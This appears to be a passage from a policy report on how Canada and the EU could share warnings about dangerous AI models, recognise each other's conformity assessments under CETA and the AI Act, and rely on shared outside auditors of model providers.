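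The longest delay begins at hour 20, when the provider has reason to suspect its model and then has two days to report. It might not report at all, because the AI Act defines critical infrastructure by reference to an EU directive on European infrastructure, and the provider's lawyers could argue that a substation in Québec doesn't count. The better reading is that the provider should report, because the Act's definition of a serious incident isn't limited to events in the EU and the same model is on sale in the EU. The AI Office could remove the doubt with a sentence of guidance.

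In Canada, the warning stalls at hour 30 because it is in a classified report. The government was right to protect the attack instructions, and the AI Office doesn't need them yet. At hour 31, the institute could send the AI Office an unclassified notice with the name and version of the model, the type of control software, signs of an attack and the first steps operators should take. The notice would arrive 29 hours before the attack in Belgium and 37 hours before the provider's report. The government would have to decide in advance who may approve such a notice, because that person may be unavailable at hour 31.

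The AI Office should then pass the notice at once to ENISA and the national cybersecurity authorities so that the warning reaches grid operators, and Canada should mark the notice so that these bodies may use it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security could also warn its European counterparts directly. Cybersecurity agencies routinely exchange such warnings, and this might well be the fastest route. But they may not know which model was involved or how to test it, so the institute and the AI Office still need to talk to each other.

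If the criminals had attacked Belgium first, the provider would have reported to the AI Office within two days of learning of its model's role. No rule would require the office to tell Canada, and Article 78 would probably prevent it from forwarding the report. The office could instead send a notice without trade secrets, or ask the provider to inform the institute.

Early notices will sometimes be wrong. The agent's instructions might turn out to be misleading evidence, and a provider would be angry if its model were wrongly blamed for a blackout. The institute can label the notice unconfirmed, send it only to people who can act on it and correct it the next day. Grid operators may lose a night's work to a false alarm, but that is less harmful than the blackout that could follow if no one warned them.

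The two bodies can find most of these delays before a real attack by running the invented incident as an exercise. They could use real telephone numbers, send a test document through the classified registry, and time each step. If the document takes four days to reach a cleared reader in Brussels, they will know not to depend on that route for a warning.

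## Getting one side to accept the other's results

Canada and the EU already accept each other's test results for some ordinary products under the conformity assessment protocol to CETA, their trade agreement. In December 2025 they named the protocol as a possible basis for recognising checks on products that contain AI. Article 39 of the AI Act could also let Canadian bodies carry out such checks for the European market. Neither arrangement covers a model evaluation like the Montréal team's, but the AI Office can still receive it as evidence.

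### How the CETA protocol works

Imagine a laboratory in Calgary that wants to certify gas detectors for European refineries. Under the protocol, which Global Affairs Canada's *Text of the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement* reproduces, the process has six steps:

1. An accreditation body confirms that the laboratory is competent to test detectors against EU rules. This can be an accreditor from an EU country or a Canadian one that the EU has recognised for this kind of product.
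2. Canada designates the laboratory by notifying the EU and sending the accreditation certificate.
3. The EU has 30 days to object, either because information is missing or because it has reason to think the laboratory doesn't qualify. If it has no objection, it gives the laboratory an identification number and lists it in NANDO, a public database of approved bodies.
4. The EU accepts the laboratory's results on terms at least as good as those for European laboratories. The manufacturer's nationality and the detector's country of origin make no difference.
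5. European inspectors can still check the detectors and take dangerous ones off the market. The EU must then inform Canada promptly.
6. If the laboratory's work looks unreliable, the EU can challenge its competence and, with well-founded reasons, refuse its results in the meantime. If the dispute is still open after 120 days, the EU can stop recognising the laboratory, provided it can show objectively that the results are unreliable.

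Canada must withdraw the designation if the laboratory's accreditation lapses. Certificates the laboratory issued earlier remain valid unless the EU has reason to believe the laboratory was already incompetent when it issued them.

The Calgary laboratory tests against European rules, and the protocol doesn't require either side to treat the other's rules as equivalent. The protocol saves the manufacturer from paying a second laboratory abroad, but a detector sold in both markets must still meet both sets of requirements. A Canadian body that checked AI products under the protocol would likewise have to apply the AI Act.

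The Standards Council of Canada, a federal body, would probably accredit the laboratory. According to the council's *About CETA*, the EU recognised it in February 2021 as competent to accredit for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, such as gas detectors for refineries. The council also notifies the EU of Canadian bodies for most products. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, which houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, does this for radio equipment and electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another). The department therefore already has experience of getting Canadian results accepted in Europe.

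### What the protocol covers and how much it is used

The protocol covers eleven product categories and lists six more as priorities for later. The table shows both groups and the progress that the European co-operation for Accreditation, the association of European accreditors, described when the EU recognised the Canadian council.

| Status | Product categories |
|---|---|
| Covered, with recognised bodies on both sides | Radio and telecommunications equipment; electromagnetic compatibility |
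| Covered; the EU has recognised Canada's accreditor | Equipment for explosive atmospheres |
| Covered, and included in the accreditors' first recognition procedure | Electrical and electronic equipment; construction products; machinery |
| Covered, but left for a later stage of that procedure | Toys; measuring instruments; hot-water boilers; noise from outdoor equipment; recreational boats |
| Not covered, but on the priority list | Medical devices; pressure equipment; gas appliances; personal protective equipment; rail systems; ship equipment |

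There seems to be no official total of the bodies that have used the protocol. Each side must publish a list of the bodies it recognises, so an official could count the Canadian ones in NANDO. The two categories with recognised bodies on both sides had a head start because they came from an earlier agreement Canada and the EU signed in 1998.

Progress elsewhere has been slow. Global Affairs Canada's *7th meeting of the Committee on Trade in Goods* (2026) describes an October 2025 discussion between the officials who manage the protocol. The EU complained that European companies still found Canada's requirements unclear, especially the provincial ones, and asked for a single federal office where European bodies could get information and recognition. Canada had been asking since April 2023 to add pressure equipment, gas appliances and protective equipment, but the EU would discuss this only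 after Canada had dealt with its concerns. Canada replied that bodies from around the world had managed to get Canadian accreditation, and suggested that adding a category such as AI could increase interest in the protocol.

That would be a risky way to revive it. The two sides had spent more than two years discussing whether to add pressure vessels, even though the technical requirements for them are well established. Requirements for AI products are newer, and assessors have less experience with them.

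The accreditors cooperate more easily. The Canadian council and its European counterparts have worked under an agreement since 2016. They have renewed it and extended the time between reviews from three years to five, according to European co-operation for Accreditation's *Canada and the European Union strengthen accreditation partnership*. If governments agree on AI, the accreditors can build on this existing relationship.

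### What Article 39 adds

In the EU, a notified body is an outside organisation that a member state has approved to carry out conformity assessments. *Article 39* of the AI Act (European Commission) allows a body from a non-EU country to do the same work if that country has an agreement with the EU. The body must meet the requirements for notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". It "may be authorised", so qualifying does not give it a right to approval.

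The EU's lawmakers wanted the Commission to use this provision. According to the European Commission's *Recital 127*, which explains the article's purpose, the Commission should actively explore international instruments and pursue mutual recognition agreements. The article applies from 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39*, but the high-risk rules these bodies would assess against don't start until December 2027 at the earliest.

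Article 39 would create less work for Canadian bodies than it first appears, because many high-risk AI systems need no outside assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), by staff at Germany's national accreditation body, sorts these systems by the procedure they need.

- For biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, providers can generally check their own work if they fully apply European harmonised standards. Otherwise, they need a notified body.
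- For systems used in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, providers follow an internal procedure without a notified body.
- For AI in products such as toys and medical devices, providers generally follow the procedure in the law on that product. An AI system counts as high-risk under this part of the Act only if product law requires an outside assessment.

A Toronto company that sells software for ranking job applicants has no use for a Canadian notified body, because the AI Act lets the company assess the software itself. A facial recognition company might need one, but the CETA protocol doesn't cover biometric software. It doesn't cover medical devices either, which are only on the priority list. AI-enabled toys are a better fit, since both the protocol and the AI Act cover toys.

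Canada has some leverage to ask that more goods be covered. Under the protocol, the two sides must give "positive consideration" to adding goods that later become subject to outside assessment. If the EU refuses, it must explain why when Canada asks. The AI Act came after CETA, so Canada could formally ask to add a specific group of AI-enabled products and at least obtain a written answer.

### Why a model evaluation fits neither arrangement

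The AI Act requires conformity assessments only for high-risk AI systems, so a general-purpose model can go on sale in the EU without a certificate from any outside body. The Montréal team's test is therefore not a conformity assessment, and the same test run in Paris wouldn't be one either. The EU has given no private evaluator the power to declare a model compliant, so it isn't treating Canadian evaluators worse than European ones.

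The CETA protocol covers testing and inspection as well as certification, so a laboratory's measurements can qualify. But it applies only to goods on its list, and only where a government recognises non-governmental bodies to assess them. A model that people use over the internet isn't on the list, and the institute is part of the government.

The Montréal team's work could still have some effect in the EU through a product. Suppose a manufacturer puts a general-purpose model inside a talking toy, the law requires an outside assessment, and the EU recognises a Canadian body to do it. The assessor might read the team's report to learn how the model behaves and then certify the toy, and European authorities would accept the certificate. However, the certificate would cover only the toy and would give the AI Office very little information about whether the same model could help criminals break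 into a power grid.

The EU could change this by requiring outside certification for its most capable models, but then it would have to decide what a model must do to pass. Until it does, officials on both sides should work towards relying on each other's model evaluations and reserve recognition for products.

### Where the exploratory talks stand

In December 2025, Canada and the EU promised exploratory talks on AI-enabled products. By early December 2026, neither had announced that the talks had begun, though officials may be meeting without publicity. The promise gave political backing to a conversation already under way, since officials had agreed at the October 2025 committee meeting to continue discussing possible mutual recognition for both AI and cybersecurity.

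The public record shows little progress since then. The 2026 plan in Global Affairs Canada's *Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement Regulatory Cooperation Forum* (2026) has two formal projects, on consumer product safety and on charging heavy electric vehicles. AI appears only in planned sessions between standards bodies. When ministers met in March 2026, the CETA Joint Committee highlighted "opportunities for closer cooperation" under the protocol but announced nothing specific on AI.

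The summit in October 2026 did not visibly change this. Leaders said they aimed to bring standards closer through CETA, which might help later. The new Digital Trade Agreement does not appear to help directly, since the European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026) describes rules on data flows, electronic contracts and consumer protection, but no recognition of AI assessments.

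The politics of CETA may also slow the talks. The agreement has applied only provisionally since 2017, because not every EU country has ratified it. Canada's envoy to the EU said Brussels took wording on ratification out of the summit statement, according to CP24's *Brussels removed talk of ratifying Canada trade deal in EU summit text* (2026). The protocol works without full ratification, but European officials may be reluctant to draw attention to CETA by expanding it.

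Cybersecurity is probably the better subject for a first agreement. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected products, applies in full from 11 December 2027. At the October 2025 meeting, Canada said extending the CETA protocol would be the most effective way to recognise checks under that law, and offered to join workshops on how Canadian bodies could obtain accreditation. The EU committed to exploring how recognition could work. If the two sides succeed, they can use the same accreditors and procedures for AI-enabled products.

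*Canada and EU announce ‘ever-closer association’ to bolster economic security* (Smith, 2026) reports that leaders want to finish defining Canada's closer association with the EU by June 2027. Officials could ask them to set a date for the AI talks as part of that work.

### A Canadian report in Brussels

The Montréal team doesn't have to wait for any of this. Its report could reach the AI Office in at least five ways.

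| Route | Who has to act | Is it open to Canadians? | How the AI Office would receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report under the Code of Practice | A provider that has signed the Code | Yes | As part of the provider's own evidence |
| Other proof of compliance | A provider that has not signed | Yes | As support for the provider's alternative method |
| Alert from the Scientific Panel | Members of the panel | Anyone can send them findings; some seats are open to non-Europeans | As grounds for an investigation or designation |
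| Evaluation under Article 92 | The Commission | The regulation doesn't exclude them, though a particular call might | As work done on the Commission's behalf |
| Complaint from a company that builds on the model | That company | Yes, as authors of the evidence | As an attachment to the complaint |

If the model carries systemic risk and the provider has invited the team to test it, the easiest way to get the findings to the AI Office is through the provider's Model Report. If the team tested the model without the provider's help, it should also send its findings directly to the AI Office, because the provider may be slow to report a bad result it didn't request.

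A provider outside the Code could use the Montréal report as partial evidence of compliance, but it would have to explain which of its duties that evidence relates to. For example, an evaluation of a model's hacking ability does not measure how well the provider protects the model's weights. Officials could check the explanation more easily if the provider compared its measures with those in the Code, point by point.

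The Scientific Panel is more useful when a provider does not want its model examined. A Canadian team cannot issue an alert or force the panel to issue one, but it can send a member a well-documented finding. Canadians can also apply when the Commission recruits new members, although at most 12 of the 60 places can go to people from outside the EU and its closest European partners. Members must be independent of AI providers and serve as individuals, so a Canadian member would not represent the institute.

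Article 92 would give Canadians the most authority, because they would be testing under the Commission's legal right of access. They would first have to pass the Commission's checks on independence and security. But the Commission would be hiring them as evaluators rather than accepting a report they had already written. The Montréal team's earlier work might persuade the Commission to hire the team, which would then probably have to run the test again on the Commission's terms.

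A narrower option is a complaint to the AI Office. Under Article 89, a company that has built an AI system on a general-purpose model can complain that the model's provider has broken the Act. If a German software company learned from the Montréal report that its supplier had hidden a serious weakness, it could attach the report to its complaint.

The AI Office can treat a Canadian report as it would one from a European team and explain in writing how much weight it gave the result, though none of these routes obliges it to agree with the report. If it repeatedly explained its decisions this way, Canadian evaluators would learn what a useful report must contain.

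### An AI Office finding in Canada

Now suppose the AI Office tests the same model and finds that it can break into networks, and the Commission restricts its sale in the EU. The restriction has no legal force in Canada, and no Canadian authority has a general power to impose a matching one. Anyone in Canada can read the decision if the Commission publishes it, but otherwise the confidentiality rules may prevent the Commission from sharing the details with Canada.

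The institute could use a published decision when asking the provider for access and advising the minister. A federal department that used the model to help make administrative decisions could test its own system and stop using it. If the provider had told Canadian customers that the model was useless to hackers, the Competition Bureau could investigate the claim, and investigators would know from the European test what to look for. A judge might want to hear from the people who ran the test before deciding whether to accept it as evidence.

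The finding would be easier to share if it concerned a consumer product. Under a November 2018 arrangement, Health Canada and the Commission regularly exchange information between Safety Gate, the EU's warning system for dangerous products, and RADAR, its Canadian counterpart. They also plan to share testing methods and results when possible. A warning about a dangerous talking toy could therefore reach a Canadian regulator that can act on it, but there is no comparable recipient for a warning about the AI model inside the toy.

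If the provider fixes the model for Europe and sells the same version everywhere, Canadians might benefit too. But it could also withdraw the model from the EU and leave it on sale in Canada, and the Canadian government would have few ways to object.

### Barriers to recognition, and possible remedies

Canada has no law that requires developers to test their models, but the CETA protocol lets a Canadian body assess products against EU rules whether or not Canada has similar ones. Recognition is supposed to be mutual, however, and the EU has already insisted that the protocol should benefit both sides equally. A European body would gain nothing from the right to assess models against Canadian requirements that don't exist. Canada could offer something in return by passing a short law that required providers of the most capable models to have them tested, and by accepting tests done for the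 EU. Even without a law, it could accept European results for government purchases.

A shortage of accredited evaluators is harder to fix. The international standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, would give accreditors a starting point, but they also need a stable method for each test. They could begin with a narrow test, such as running an agreed set of hacking tasks and recording every setting. Accreditation would then show that a team can run those tasks reliably, not that it can discover every dangerous ability. Officials should also be careful with certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. These certificates cover procedures, so a company can hold one and still release a dangerous model.

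European standards for AI products are also unfinished. Providers of biometric systems need an outside assessor if they cannot fully apply harmonised standards, so missing standards increase the demand for assessors and leave them with less to assess against. At the October 2025 meeting, Canada urged the EU to base its standards on international ones. The EU answered that it always examines these first, but that they do not always serve the AI Act's aims, for example for high-risk systems. Both positions are reasonable, because a company would prefer one worldwide standard, but following a standard that omits a European legal requirement doesn't show that a product meets that requirement.

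The standards bodies can work on this without a treaty. According to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN, CENELEC and SCC strengthen our cooperation on standards* (2025), European and Canadian standards bodies already discuss AI and data in the forum on regulatory cooperation. Wood-burning boilers show how the work might go. European manufacturers can self-declare that small boilers meet the European standard, but the Canadian standard requires outside certification. This is expensive, so manufacturers offer only a few of their boilers in Canada. A Canadian standards organisation has therefore been adapting the European standard for Canada, and a European working group began reviewing its changes in 2025. The two sides are reducing the gap by writing a common text, but the work on boilers has taken years.

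Models also change far more often than boilers. Suppose the provider updates its model every six weeks and a full evaluation takes four. Officials would have a current result for only two weeks out of every six. If the team could check an update in one week by repeating a sample of the tasks, officials would have a current result for five. Each result should therefore apply to a named version and list the changes that require a new test, such as further training or powerful new tools, but not corrections to the text of the chatbot's menus. The team should repeat the full evaluation when the sample shows an unexpected change, and perhaps once a year regardless.

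This differs from the protocol's treatment of withdrawn laboratories, whose old certificates normally remain valid. A gas detector is usually unchanged a year after it passes, but an AI model may have completely different weights under the same product name.

Liability is another reason for caution. If the Montréal team reported a low risk, the AI Office relied on the report, and criminals then used the model to shut down a hospital, the hospital might sue the provider and perhaps the team. The CETA protocol wouldn't help settle the case, because it leaves each side's civil liability laws unchanged. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have liability insurance unless the state takes on the risk, but there is no equivalent rule for independent evaluators of general-purpose models. A university team could hesitate to publish a reassuring result if a mistake might bankrupt it.

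The team can reduce its liability by stating exactly what it tested and how sure it is. "The model failed these 200 tasks under these conditions" is easier to defend than "the model is safe". Contracts can limit the damages the provider may claim from the team, and the governments could insure evaluators who work for them. The provider should still be responsible for its model, because an evaluator that has to pay for every failure will eventually stop giving clear answers.

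An arrangement between Canada and the EU could conflict with trade rules on equal treatment if it is too exclusive. Under World Trade Organization rules on product requirements, a government generally may not treat similar goods from one member worse than those from another. The CETA protocol avoids part of this problem because the EU accepts a recognised Canadian laboratory's results for a product from any country. An American product tested in Calgary therefore gets the same treatment as a Canadian one. But an equally competent laboratory in Tokyo might object that it can't get the same recognition.

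WTO rules allow and even encourage mutual recognition agreements, so Canada and the EU wouldn't have to invite every other country at once. Publishing their criteria and letting other countries apply would reduce their legal risk. The rules for goods may not apply to a model people use over the internet, which looks more like a service. The rules for services also favour openness, because a country that recognises another's qualifications must give others a fair chance to negotiate a comparable arrangement. Reliance is also simpler here, because the AI Office can judge reports from Montréal, Tokyo or Nairobi on their merits.

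### Sharing the same auditors

Canada and the EU could avoid many of these problems, without a treaty, by relying on the same outside auditor. The provider would hire the auditor and give it access once, and the auditor would send one report, with the provider's consent, to both the AI Office and the Canadian institute. The AI Office would therefore not be passing confidential information to Canada.

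On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If Canada and the EU want copies of the audits, they should ask now, while the companies are still writing the contracts.

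These audits may not include tests of dangerous abilities. Internal controls are a company's procedures for managing risk, and an auditor can check whether staff followed them without running the model. Such an audit would help answer some of the AI Office's questions, such as who had access to the weights, but it could not replace the Montréal team's evaluation. The auditors might also run the hacking tests if their contract includes that work and they have the right staff.

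Independence would be a bigger problem. An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason not to upset it. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have made the same criticism of the AI Act's use of private assessors contracted by providers. Such a contract could also prevent an auditor from later testing the same company's model for the Commission under Article 92. Officials could then use the auditor's work as a source for the Model Report, but the auditor would be a poor choice to check that report.

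The two governments could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing auditors from a list they had both approved and collecting the fees through a common fund. They should at least insist on speaking to the auditor without the company present. A company should also have to change auditors every few years, though this may be difficult at first because few organisations have both the technical skill and the necessary access.

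American control over access is harder to deal with. An order like the one that cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models in June 2026 could stop an American auditor from using its European or Canadian employees, or perhaps from sending them its detailed findings. Canada and the EU can ask for copies of the logs during the audit, but a contract with a private company will not protect them from a government order.

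Relying on one auditor would also remove the benefit of having separate teams look for dangerous abilities. The six companies do not include Cohere or Mistral AI, so the arrangement would not cover many models sold in Canada and the EU.

Shared auditors make the most sense for facts that should be the same whoever checks them: which version is on sale, how much computing power was used in training, who can copy the weights and whether the company reported its incidents. The AI Office and the Canadian institute could accept one well-run audit of these facts and repeat a small part of it. They should keep at least two independent teams for hacking tests.
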